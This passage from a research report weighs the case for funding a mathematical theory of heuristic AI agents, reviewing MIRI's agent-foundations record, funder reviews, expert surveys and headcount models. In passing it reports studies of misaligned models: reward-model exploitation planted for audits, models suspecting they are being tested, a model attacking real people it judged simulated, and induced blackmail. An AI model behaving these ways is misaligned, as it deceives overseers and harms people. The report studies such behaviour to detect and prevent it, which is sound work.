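The record so far supports the view that useful tools don't require a theory of agency. Nobody needed to define "goal" to discover the mistranslated training data. The opposing view is that interpretability researchers lack definitions of their basic concepts, so they can't tell what to look for or when a search is complete. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), whose coauthors include Nanda and Lindsey, called for conceptual as well as practical improvements to the field's methods. Levine wants precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" that researchers can use to measure an AI system's goals and beliefs, or to establish that it has none.

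Some of the definitions that interpretability lacks have nothing to do with agency. An image classifier has features but no goals, so what counts as a feature is a question about networks in general, as is how much reconstruction error is acceptable. Levine treats defining a learned concept as a problem in algebra, separate from defining an agent. Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will support interpretability and give safety work rigorous foundations. They argue that networks are hard to understand more because they are complex than because anything is hidden, since researchers can record every weight and activation. If the lack of a definition of a feature is holding interpretability back, the next theorist should work on neural networks before a theory of heuristic agents.

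Even a complete record of a network's activations wouldn't show which of them amount to a goal or a belief. For example, one auditor might report that the model from the 2025 audit wants high scores from reward models, and another might report that it has 52 habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Both descriptions fit its behavior on the 52 known flaws in reward models. If the model reads about a 53rd, the first auditor expects it to exploit the new flaw and the second doesn't. An auditor who doesn't know what distinguishes a goal from a set of habits might not think to run this test.

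Marks and colleagues devised a very similar test without a formal theory. They checked whether the model exploited flaws that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting. Good experimenters can often manage with a rough idea of what a goal is. But Marks and colleagues also knew what they had planted in the model and could design the test around it. A theory that predicted generalizations from training would be most useful to someone auditing an ordinary model, who doesn't know which ones to check.

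Beliefs raise a similar problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to measure whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, even when it didn't say so. They sampled 50 positions from each transcript and counted the model as aware if the description of any position referred to a test. Since nobody can observe the model's actual belief, they checked whether the measure changed as expected. It was higher on test transcripts than in real use, and it fell when they made the tests more realistic. It flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts of real programming work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

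This is good evidence that the tool detects something like suspicion. But the measure doesn't distinguish a model with one suspicious moment from one that seems suspicious throughout, or a 5 percent suspicion from near certainty. That matters if the model behaves differently only when it is fairly confident it is being tested. With a definition of belief that included degrees, researchers would know what to calibrate the measure against.

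How developers should respond to a failure can also depend on whether it came from the model's goals or its beliefs. In Levine's example, a pizza delivery drone with a harmless goal is dangerous if its map labels a highway as the destination. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people while reasoning that they were simulated. If it believed this, developers should work on how the model judges what is real. If it would have attacked anyway and the reasoning was an excuse, improving that judgment wouldn't help. Researchers can't in general tell which is true from behavior alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved. They might be able to tell from activations, but only if they can identify which ones represent a belief that guides the model's actions.

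Researchers can already roughly distinguish representations that work like motives from those used to talk about motives. They change a representation and see whether the model acts differently, which requires no theory of agency. Anthropic's team found several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. Most were connected to features for discussing desperation, and one to features for acting on it. Strengthening that one made the model resort to blackmail in a test, while strengthening the others had no effect.

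For a heuristic agent, though, a negative result on such a test is hard to interpret. Suppressing the hex-code feature changed the answer to a question about color codes but not to one about grass. A harmful rule could likewise have no effect in any scenario an auditor tries and still control the model's behavior in another. To establish that a feature is harmless, an auditor needs some idea of when it would matter.

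The same gap makes it hard to know when an audit is finished. In *AuditBench*, the agent limited to ordinary chat identified one planted behavior, concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 investigations, but identified another, deferring to users, in only 17. If investigations are independent, four in a row will all miss the second behavior about 29 percent of the time, but almost never the first. An auditor who has found nothing doesn't know which kind of behavior might remain, and nobody has measured a detection rate for kinds that haven't been planted.

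Those rates have to come from experiments, not from a definition of "goal". A definition also wouldn't fix the most common failures in *AuditBench*, where the agent underused its tools or couldn't separate evidence from noise. It would mainly help show that a model has no dangerous goals, which current audits can't do.

Researchers could test whether a formal definition of a goal is worth having. They could give some models a general objective and others a matching collection of separate habits, then ask auditors to predict how each model will behave in situations that reveal the difference. If auditors who use the formal definition do no better than auditors with the same tools and a good intuitive sense of what a goal is, interpretability can do without the definition for now.

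## The record of agent-foundations research

MIRI researchers spent about a decade looking for precise definitions of this sort, and the results disappointed many people, eventually including the heads of MIRI. This doesn't show that no mathematical theory of agents is worth the effort, because the research could have fallen short in several ways, each with different implications for a theory of heuristic agents. The researchers might have discovered very little, learned about the wrong kind of agent, or worked too slowly to affect how people build AI.

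### What MIRI set out to do

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for years its staff mostly wrote and organized events about the risks of advanced AI. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, laid out the plan. They wanted to know how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify good goals formally, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Most of the questions they thought researchers could already work on concerned reliability. These became the four problems of HRAD:

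- Realistic world models: how should an agent learn about a world that it is itself part of? (Solomonoff induction and AIXI both place the agent outside its environment.)
- Decision theory: what would an ideal decision procedure be?
- Logical uncertainty: how should an agent reason about mathematical facts it has no time to work out?
- Vingean reflection: how can an agent reason reliably about agents more intelligent than itself, such as its own successors?

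Soares and Fallenstein didn't think testing could replace this work. They cited a 2002 experiment in which an automatic search for an oscillator circuit instead produced one that used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that circuit. For a system smarter than people, they wanted a formal account of the problem it is meant to solve, and another of why a practical system should be expected to solve it. The second would have to wait for a practical system, but they thought researchers could start on the first right away, whether such systems were ten years off or a hundred.

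MIRI took the history of computer chess as its model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible continuations and works backward from the final positions. No computer can search the full tree, but someone who understands it can explain why a practical shortcut should work. MIRI wanted a similar idealized description of intelligence in general.

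A theory of heuristic agents belongs mostly to the half of the program that MIRI postponed. In chess, the game tree determines which move is best, but it doesn't explain why Leela's network finds a winning sacrifice in its middle layers and then plays a quiet move instead.

Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, lists the main results of this tradition, some of them by people who worked near MIRI and not for it:

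- Tiling agents: an attempt to let an agent trust successors that reason as it does, despite theorems that limit what a logical system can prove about itself.
- Corrigibility: a statement of the problem of designing an agent that doesn't resist correction or shutdown, with proofs that some simple solutions fail.
- Reflective oracles: a way for agents to reason about others as powerful as themselves without contradiction, by allowing random answers to some questions.
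- Logical induction: MIRI's main answer to the problem of logical uncertainty.
- Updateless and functional decision theory: rules under which an agent chooses as if for every copy of its decision procedure at once, so that two identical programs can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma.
- Risks from learned optimization: an argument that training can produce mesa-optimizers whose goals differ from the training objective.
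- Cartesian frames: a mathematical description of the different ways to divide a world into an agent and its environment.
- Infra-Bayesianism: a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses don't include the true world, in which the agent prepares for the worst case within a set of possibilities.
- Factored space models: a way to represent how variables depend on each other, even when some of them completely determine others.

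### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered granting MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It had trouble judging MIRI's research, partly because the work didn't fit any one academic field, so it organized an unusually thorough review.

MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy, all of them on HRAD. Four concerned logical uncertainty, and the fifth concerned how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favored work by newer staff, because the grant would pay for new staff. Four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed the four written papers, two advisors to each paper. Open Philanthropy also hired eight outside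 reviewers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research would make advanced AI safer. Then the advisors and the grant's decision-makers met for a day.

Reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about getting a theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks proofs, to reason about its own logic. Its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The advisors' discussion suggested that the five works together were about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They thought a supervised student would be a good deal faster.

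Most of the advisors doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Ten of those years have passed, and developments so far look a lot like this scenario, since every leading AI system is a product of deep learning.

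Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the larger grant. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that the research had little potential compared with other work it might fund. It still made a grant because it had doubts about that conclusion, because MIRI had played an early role in explaining the alignment problem, and because it valued having people in the field who think differently. Of the four advisors, Christiano had thought about these topics the longest and was the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

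The review's value as evidence about the research is debatable. MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If that was right, their lack of enthusiasm is weak evidence against the research. But any research group could defend itself this way, and one reviewer did admire the theorem-prover paper. A more specific problem is that no outside reviewer saw logical induction, the result MIRI was proudest of. MIRI hadn't written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, after a presentation.

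That omission mattered within about a year. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the annual rate of the first grant, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation, the first Open Philanthropy had found who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. Open Philanthropy had also made other grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. Its advisors were still skeptical on balance, but it had become more credible that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable.

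### Dewey's critique and Soares's reply

Dewey published his own assessment of HRAD in 2017 and warned that parts of his assessment would probably prove mistaken. He accepted much of MIRI's case, including that existing ideal models of reasoning were unsatisfying and that people should be very worried if they have no description of what an advanced AI system is doing that gives them confidence in it. But he doubted that HRAD would provide that description.

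Dewey put the chance that HRAD would apply to early advanced AI systems at about 25 percent. He saw about a 20 percent chance that mature HRAD would significantly help people build aligned systems if they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10 percent after accounting for other alignment research, and considered the lower figure the relevant one for a funder.

His argument about applicability was broader than the complaint that nobody had found a use for AIXI. He had found no case where a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in it. Axioms chosen for their appeal may also use the wrong concepts. Perhaps someone can describe a recurrent neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but that description may be useless for understanding how the network works or fails.

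Dewey also thought that a promising theory would have won more advocates among AI researchers. Several had taken up MIRI's ideas about corrigibility and specifying human values, so prejudice against MIRI didn't seem to explain their lack of interest in HRAD. He raised one counterexample: few professional philosophers had become advocates of MIRI's work in philosophical decision theory, though he believed it was a very significant advance.

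Dewey instead preferred training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system would pick up the rules of thumb and sanity checks people rely on when they aren't sure which theory is correct. In this report's terms, he wanted developers to deliberately build heuristic agents that use human heuristics. This has held up well as a forecast of what developers would do. The training that reduced blackmail in Claude by giving it examples of ethical reasoning closely resembles this approach. But the approach also makes the gap in theory more serious, because people then need to know which demonstrated rules a network has learned and when it will apply them.

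Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied that small mistakes early in a design can make a system very hard to align later. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That decision still causes security holes. Soares didn't expect an advanced AI system to need a proof of safety or bug-free code. He thought a careful team would most likely fail either because it couldn't build such a system, or because it could easily see that its system was misaligned but couldn't work out how to fix it in a reasonable time.

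Soares granted that AIXI had had little influence, but said this was because it combined ideas that people in AI already used. He thought the theories of Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better examples of what he hoped for, since they help people choose the right tools and recognize progress. He also expected a good account of logical uncertainty to help with many kinds of failure, because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world has to cope with it. MIRI did not work on logical uncertainty to prevent a particular accident.

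Dewey and Soares both had a point, but Dewey was asking whether this type of theory had ever helped with a working AI system, while Soares was asking whether basic theory tends to be useful in the long run. Dewey's question should matter more to a funder who expects deep learning to produce dangerous systems within a couple of decades. One participant in the discussion objected that all four of Open Philanthropy's advisors had backgrounds in machine learning or favored approaches based on it, so they might share a blind spot. Another answered that Christiano had started out pursuing MIRI's approach and knew it about as well as anyone outside MIRI.

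Dewey was still keen to see some HRAD work funded, because few other people would do it if MIRI didn't and a 10 percent chance that it would help significantly was enough for him. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to do that work.

### MIRI changes course

By then MIRI had moved most of its effort elsewhere. In early 2017 it began a new program that involved much more engineering, and it kept most of the results private. The *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported less concrete progress than MIRI's staff had expected. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the program had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

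The failed project was a search for practical ways to build alignable AI without relying on gradient descent. Work on agent foundations continued alongside it, so the admission is not a verdict on that research. MIRI named Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, both part of agent foundations, as its most interesting public research of 2020. The failure does count against the hope of replacing deep learning with something easier to understand, but a theory of heuristic agents doesn't depend on that hope, since it would describe the agents that gradient descent produces.

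Lack of money wasn't the obstacle at this stage. According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $7.7 million in April 2020, its largest grant to MIRI up to then, and was paying for about 60 percent of MIRI's expected budget.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that its top priority would be public communication and policy. MIRI said its staff had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development. It acknowledged that alignment researchers, including its own, had made little progress relative to what was probably necessary. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also surprised some of the staff. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in late 2023, their median forecast was that human-level AI was nine years away. One person at MIRI dissented, arguing that the organization was still best at research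 and that its experience with agent foundations could help regulators write safety standards.

The agent-foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had come to doubt that such work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". It had considered giving the team a different focus or hosting it as an independent group. In the same announcement, MIRI called the team's work "stellar". Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that August that he had been out of a job for over a month and hadn't found funding yet. A network that applied for funding on behalf of several former members received only small amounts.

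A MIRI employee, speaking only for himself, later defended the bet. He thought the agent-foundations team was a "slam dunk at the time" because it produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. He thought the later, more ambitious research push had also been the right bet but had resulted in essentially nothing. His claim about the team's influence is fair, since even some researchers who disagree with MIRI about nearly everything else use the team's vocabulary. But that influence doesn't show that the work made AI systems safer, and he gave no example of developers using a theorem to change how they train or check a model.

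### Who continues the work

Some people continued to work on agent foundations without an institution. Altair has done so since the beginning of 2022. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair (2023) asks what it means for a system to optimize something, whether one can measure how much optimization happens inside it, and how to tell whether a machine-learning system contains an agent. Altair tests definitions against familiar cases, such as a ball rolling downhill or a bottle that keeps its water only while the cap is on. The agenda includes no experiments, and Altair wrote that running them at that stage would make the work look scientific without teaching anything.

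The agenda offered a rough schedule, modeled on a PhD: nothing notable for two years, material for a paper by the end of the third, and a substantial body of results, perhaps negative ones, by the end of the sixth. A commenter asked how anyone would know in the meantime whether the work was making progress. Someone else defended the slow pace by saying that Einstein noticed something odd about light at 16 and needed about ten years to turn it into a theory. But physicists had decades of measurements to check Einstein's theory against, and it is harder to be patient with a theory when nobody has said which observations would count against it.

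Agent foundations got an institution again in June 2026 with the launch of a nonprofit called Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*), since renamed Resolution. Its founders came from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how networks learn. Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat have joined it to work on agent foundations with Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni. They have announced projects on what concepts are, when one agent should trust another, and whether game theory can have better foundations, but no results so far.

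Gillen thinks the team's work, like most AI safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that efforts to slow the race toward it generally deserve higher priority. Resolution says that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how developers do deep learning at the largest scale. It hopes that some of the deep ideas from agent foundations can be applied to existing language models without waiting for the full theory. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, most of its starting money comes without conditions, and Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy. The funder's view of theory has evidently changed a good deal since 2016, although agent foundations is only one of several areas the grant will support.

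Other theorists work on similar questions with no connection to MIRI. In *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, Nayebi (2026) asks what any agent that does a task well must contain, a question partly inspired by the theorem about recovering world models. RESI, a new institute for the formal foundations of AI safety, takes cryptography as its precedent, because researchers there turned vague ideas about secrecy into definitions that engineers could use.

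### What to infer from the record

MIRI's research program made progress, though many people regard it as a failure. Its researchers proved theorems, at least one of which impressed a leading outsider. In 2023, Demski and two colleagues extended MIRI's work on logical induction to choice, in a theory of agents that run an auction among competing hypotheses. That theory is one of the closest things anyone has to a mathematics of heuristic agents.

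A better explanation is that most of the progress was on the wrong subject. Soares and Fallenstein chose to study ideal reasoning first and practical systems later. Deep learning then produced practical systems before the ideal theory was ready, and the theory turned out to have little bearing on them, as the advisors had warned in 2016.

The main exception, the work on learned optimization, supports this explanation. It was about trained networks from the start, and experimenters have used it even though it contained arguments instead of a formal theory. The researchers who traced planning in the Sokoban network call that network a mesa-optimizer, a term from this work. This is only one case, and a useful term is much easier to adopt than a theorem. Still, it is what one would expect if MIRI's difficulties came more from its choice of subject than from theorizing itself.

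People who want a theory of heuristic agents could reasonably say that they would avoid this mistake, and that MIRI had nothing to experiment on. In 2014 nobody had a very general trained agent, while theorists today can test an idea on the maze network, the Sokoban network or a language model within days. But the lack of systems to study is only part of the explanation. DeepMind had networks that learned to play Atari games by 2013, and by 2020 there were many trained agents to study. Open Philanthropy noted in 2016 that only one recently hired member of MIRI's staff had hands-on experience with machine learning. Altair, writing after the release of ChatGPT, still saw no use for experiments. Working apart from real systems was partly a choice, and theorists who like clean problems may well make the same choice again.

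Theorists who don't start from a single ideal reasoner may also have trouble connecting their definitions to real systems. The theories of auction agents and pooled subagents both model competing influences, but neither predicts how a particular trained network will choose.

Shard theory may be a closer precedent than MIRI. Pope and Turner started with trained agents and context-dependent rules, and within a year they had a network to experiment on. The maze study was informative, but four years after they published the theory, it still hasn't produced the formal predictions its critics asked for. Starting with the right object makes experiments possible, but doesn't produce a theory by itself. By contrast, Thornley got from axioms to trained agents that behave as intended, and the fractal in the activations of small transformers confirmed a formal prediction. But those theorists could choose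 their problems, and they chose ones where few steps separated the theory from a real network.

In 2024, MIRI's leaders gave lack of time as their explanation, and it applies more directly to a theory of heuristic agents than anything else in the record. MIRI began full-time research in 2013 and took three years to reach logical induction. It was another seven years before anyone published the extension to choice. If work on a theory of heuristic agents began now and progressed at the same pace, it would produce its first major theorem in 2029 and something like the auction agents in 2036, and would still have no application to trained systems.

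Automation might speed this up. Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 478* how a researcher at Resolution had AI agents formalize the resolution of singularities, a deep result in geometry that the group uses to study how networks generalize. The agents wrote some 600,000 lines in the proof language Lean in about a week, using an estimated $135,000 worth of computation. This was very fast, but the agents were formalizing mathematics that people already understood, and they followed a 112-page plan that the researcher had worked out with AI help. Resolution suggests that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions. MIRI's researchers struggled to find definitions that fit real systems, though they had plenty of statements they could prove, and it is less clear how much automated proof would have helped with finding definitions.

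How strongly should one failure count? MIRI was small. Even the expanded version that Soares hoped for in 2016, with a budget of $3 to $4 million a year, would have had nine core researchers. Suppose a group of that size had a 20 percent chance of producing a useful theory within a decade if such a theory is feasible, and a 2 percent chance if it mostly isn't. Someone who began with even odds on feasibility should then lower them after a failure to

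0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 45 percent

The drop is small because a group like this would probably have failed either way. If the chance of success in the favorable case were 70 percent, the same failure would lower the probability to about 23 percent. So people who thought in 2013 that MIRI was likely to succeed have learned much more from its record than people who always considered it a long shot. The update about a theory of heuristic agents should be smaller still, because MIRI mostly wasn't trying to build one.

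The record is more useful as a guide to how to run such a program. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to rely on experts' taste, because MIRI's theorems yielded no predictions testable on a real system, and MIRI could say beforehand that the experts wouldn't appreciate the theorems. Theorists of heuristic agents could commit to predictions about unseen maze networks, which a funder could check without having to admire the mathematics. If they went three years without one successful prediction, the funder would have a much better reason to stop than Open Philanthropy had in 2016.

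## Time, money and expert opinion in setting the priority

Funders must decide whether to pay for a theory of heuristic agents before it has made a successful prediction. They have to rely on expert opinion and on how crowded each field already is, and much depends on how long they think they have to solve alignment.

### How experts rank research areas

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, ranked technical areas of AI safety by how promising they looked, and knew of no earlier survey that had done so. They invited 515 researchers, mostly authors of papers on the areas in question, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Each respondent picked the broad categories they knew about and rated the areas within them on two statements, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement:

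- Importance: solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

An area's promise score is the product of the two averages, with a maximum of 25. Of the 105 areas, 76 received at least three ratings on both statements.

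| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge with scale | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and situational awareness | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 |
| 46 | Lifelong learning and goal-directedness in language-model agents | 3.67 | 3.56 | 13.04 |
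| 53 | Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 |
| 59 | Embedded agency (agents that reason about themselves as part of their environment) | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 |
| 60 | Analyzing features and circuits | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 |
| 68 | Theoretical foundations of deep learning | 2.67 | 3.33 | 8.89 |

The experts clearly preferred testing to theory. But they also ranked applied interpretability far above the study of features and circuits, which ranked just below embedded agency. They seem to have favored practical work over fundamental work of any kind. Even deep-learning theory, which has produced some precise and useful predictions, was near the bottom.

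The exact ranks could easily have been different. Only four people rated tests for deception, and if one of them had scored tractability two points lower, the area would have dropped from third place to tenth. Different areas were also usually rated by different groups of people. The ten people who rated decision theory had chosen theoretical foundations as a category they knew, so most of them were presumably not hostile to theory. That makes their middling scores harder to dismiss than the lukewarm reviews MIRI got in 2016 from computer scientists outside its field. But specialists in testing may simply be more enthusiastic about their own subject than theorists are about theirs, and O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check for this because the survey was anonymous.

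They also acknowledge that their definitions may have disadvantaged slow research, and two years is a short time for a theory. None of the 105 areas was a theory of heuristic agents. Goal-directedness in language-model agents is probably the closest, and it did somewhat better than the two areas that cover most of classical agent foundations.

Ten experts who have read the same papers provide less evidence than ten independent experts would. If, for illustration, the errors of any two raters have a correlation of 0.5, ten ratings carry about as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8 independent ones. The survey is decent evidence that people in the field expect more from testing over the next couple of years, but weak evidence about a mathematical theory of heuristic agents, which it didn't ask about.

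### Where the people and money are

Few AI safety researchers work on theory. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists the equivalent of about 600 full-time researchers in technical AI safety. The totals for organizations still active are 8 people in agent foundations, 122 in interpretability and 100 in evaluations. The paper removes MIRI's ten researchers from its count in 2024.

These numbers are rough estimates based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles, published work and a good deal of intuition. Each organization goes into a single category, so Anthropic appears only as 40 interpretability researchers, although it has many other safety teams. One commenter noticed that past counts had always needed upward revision and inferred that the current one might be too low by 50 to 100 percent.

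Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) divides the field by research agenda instead and finds a similar imbalance. It estimates that 100 to 200 people work on reverse-engineering networks and 50 to 100 on sparse autoencoders and similar methods. Several theoretical agendas have between 1 and 10 people each, and the one Vanessa Kosoy leads has 3. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and the same person can appear under more than one agenda.

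The experts who rated embedded agency in the survey gave an average of 3.09, barely above neutral, to the claim that $10 million would bring significant, measurable progress. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year (an illustrative figure), that sum would pay for 25 people for two years, about three times the eight in agent foundations. The experts apparently didn't think lack of money was the main obstacle to progress.

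Theorists have more money available now than in 2024. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight projects that year at about $12 million. The same funder has since given $160 million to Resolution alone, though not all of it is for agent foundations and the money may have to last several years.

The UK's AI Security Institute has also become an important funder through its Alignment Project. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applicants and funded 60 projects. The funding totaled £27 million, or about £450,000 per project, and £5.6 million of the total came from OpenAI. The winners include economists who study how rules and incentives shape the behavior of AI systems. Another grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of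 Stanford, who are testing a training method designed to make it easier to predict which of many possible solutions a network will settle on.

This money may not be steady. The government announced the grants in February 2026 and promised a second round in the same announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A later notice, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, says applications are closed and that a similar program is unlikely in 2026.

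One of the fund's research agendas, UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, comes close to asking for a theory of heuristic agents. *Learning Theory* argues that most explanations of why models fail in unfamiliar situations, such as that the model had learned a brittle shortcut, are stories made up after the fact. The institute wants theories that could have predicted the failures. It also wants guarantees that apply to agents able to run on the hardware of the largest current models, rather than to idealizations like Solomonoff induction. A mathematician could work on these questions for years without being counted under agent foundations, so the headcount of eight probably understates how many people might contribute to such a theory.

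These spending decisions add only a little evidence to the survey, because funders consult many of the same experts and researchers go where there are jobs. The Alignment Project is a partial exception. At its launch, the institute wrote in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the safety community underrated. Its grants therefore reflect a judgment that differs from the usual one, made by people with some incentive to be right.

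### The value of one more researcher

A low ranking and a small headcount push in opposite directions, and a simple model shows how to weigh them against each other.

Suppose there are 50 theorists and 1,000 empirical researchers, and that every doubling of a field adds the same amount of value. Returns are then logarithmic. If theory has importance weight w and empirical work has the rest,

total value = w × ln(theorists) + (1 − w) × ln(empirical researchers)

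One more theorist adds about w/50, and one more empirical researcher adds about (1 − w)/1,000. All these figures are illustrative. If the weight w is 10 percent, the theorist adds 0.10/50 = 0.002 and the empirical researcher adds 0.90/1,000 = 0.0009, so the theorist adds more than twice as much. They add the same amount when w is 50/1,050, or about 4.8 percent.

That threshold is theory's current share of researchers, because under logarithmic returns the next person should go into theory whenever its weight exceeds its share. In the 2025 headcount, 8 of about 600 researchers worked on theory, so a weight above about 1.3 percent would be enough.

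A weight of 4.8 percent means that doubling the 50 theorists would do one twentieth as much good as doubling the 1,000 empirical researchers. Someone who thinks that 50 more theorists would do far less good than that should direct the next person to other work.

The model is biased toward small fields. If one of a thousand researchers worked in a field, any weight above 0.1 percent would justify hiring a second, and almost any eccentric idea could be given that much weight. The model also assumes logarithmic returns, which rule out a critical mass. Perhaps five theorists working on heuristic agents would achieve nothing and thirty would achieve a great deal, in which case the value of hiring a sixth depends on whether twenty-four more will follow.

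A more realistic version of the example would account for differences in what people are good at. David Manheim, who helped classify the arguments for HRAD, has defended mathematical safety research on the grounds that most of the people likely to do it are less suited to experiments on language models. If a mathematician would be only half as productive at experiments as the usual empirical researcher, the threshold for theory in the example falls from 4.8 to about 2.4 percent. By the same reasoning, a good experimenter with no taste for proofs should keep doing experiments, even if theory is neglected.

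Manheim also argued that language-model safety was no longer badly short of funding, so mathematicians weren't taking money from it. That argument is now harder to defend. In the 2025 survey, 31 respondents gave priority to preparing for dangerous capabilities, and five of them said, without being asked, that the main obstacle was a lack of money for talented people. The Alignment Project rejected more than 90% of applications.

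### How much short timelines reduce the value of theory

How much priority the theory deserves depends heavily on how much time remains. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. They put the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. If these forecasts are right, a theory begun today and developed at MIRI's pace would come too late.

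Vladimir Nesov argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that long-term research can still be worth starting even if AI timelines are short, because AI systems that can do research could take it over. Even a hopelessly incomplete agenda gives people something to ask those systems to work on. Without one, people would depend much more on the systems' own judgment about which problems matter.

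A commenter on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* replied that a half-finished paper may be better than nothing, but that short timelines still cut the usefulness of such research by a factor of about ten. Deep theory takes time away from work on existing systems and policy. If the agenda is mistaken, passing it on could entrench bad ideas. The commenter also suspected that theorists like the argument for long-horizon research because it lets them carry on with their current work.

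The factor of ten is a guess, but a cut that large changes which researcher adds more in the example. Theory's weight falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, so one more theorist adds 0.0002, less than a quarter of the empirical researcher's 0.0009. For the theorist to add more after such a cut, theory's original weight would have to exceed one third, or about 12 percent with the real headcount.

The size of the factor depends on what theorists leave behind. An AI system that can replace the best human researchers could presumably reprove most of a theorist's lemmas in an afternoon, so partial results would save it little time. A good statement of the problem might be much more useful, especially with a test such as predicting what unseen maze networks will do. When AI systems carry out safety research, people have to check work by systems whose goals are in doubt, and checking is easier if people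 have already decided what would count as success. Theorists with little time therefore have a reason to work on problem statements and tests first. This argument gives less support to agendas whose main output is theorems about ideal agents.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering several timelines and multiplying the probability of each scenario by how much good a given effort would do in it. Suppose there is a 65 percent chance that AI surpasses top experts before 2028, the top of the AI Futures Project's range, and that theory has a weight of 1 percent in that case and 15 percent otherwise. The combined weight is 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 15 = 5.9 percent, just above the 4.8 percent threshold. But if safety work of every kind does only half as much good in the slower scenario, the combined weight drops to about 4.0 percent, below the threshold.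 So people who agree on the forecast can still disagree about the next hire because of unstated judgments about how much good safety work would do in each scenario.

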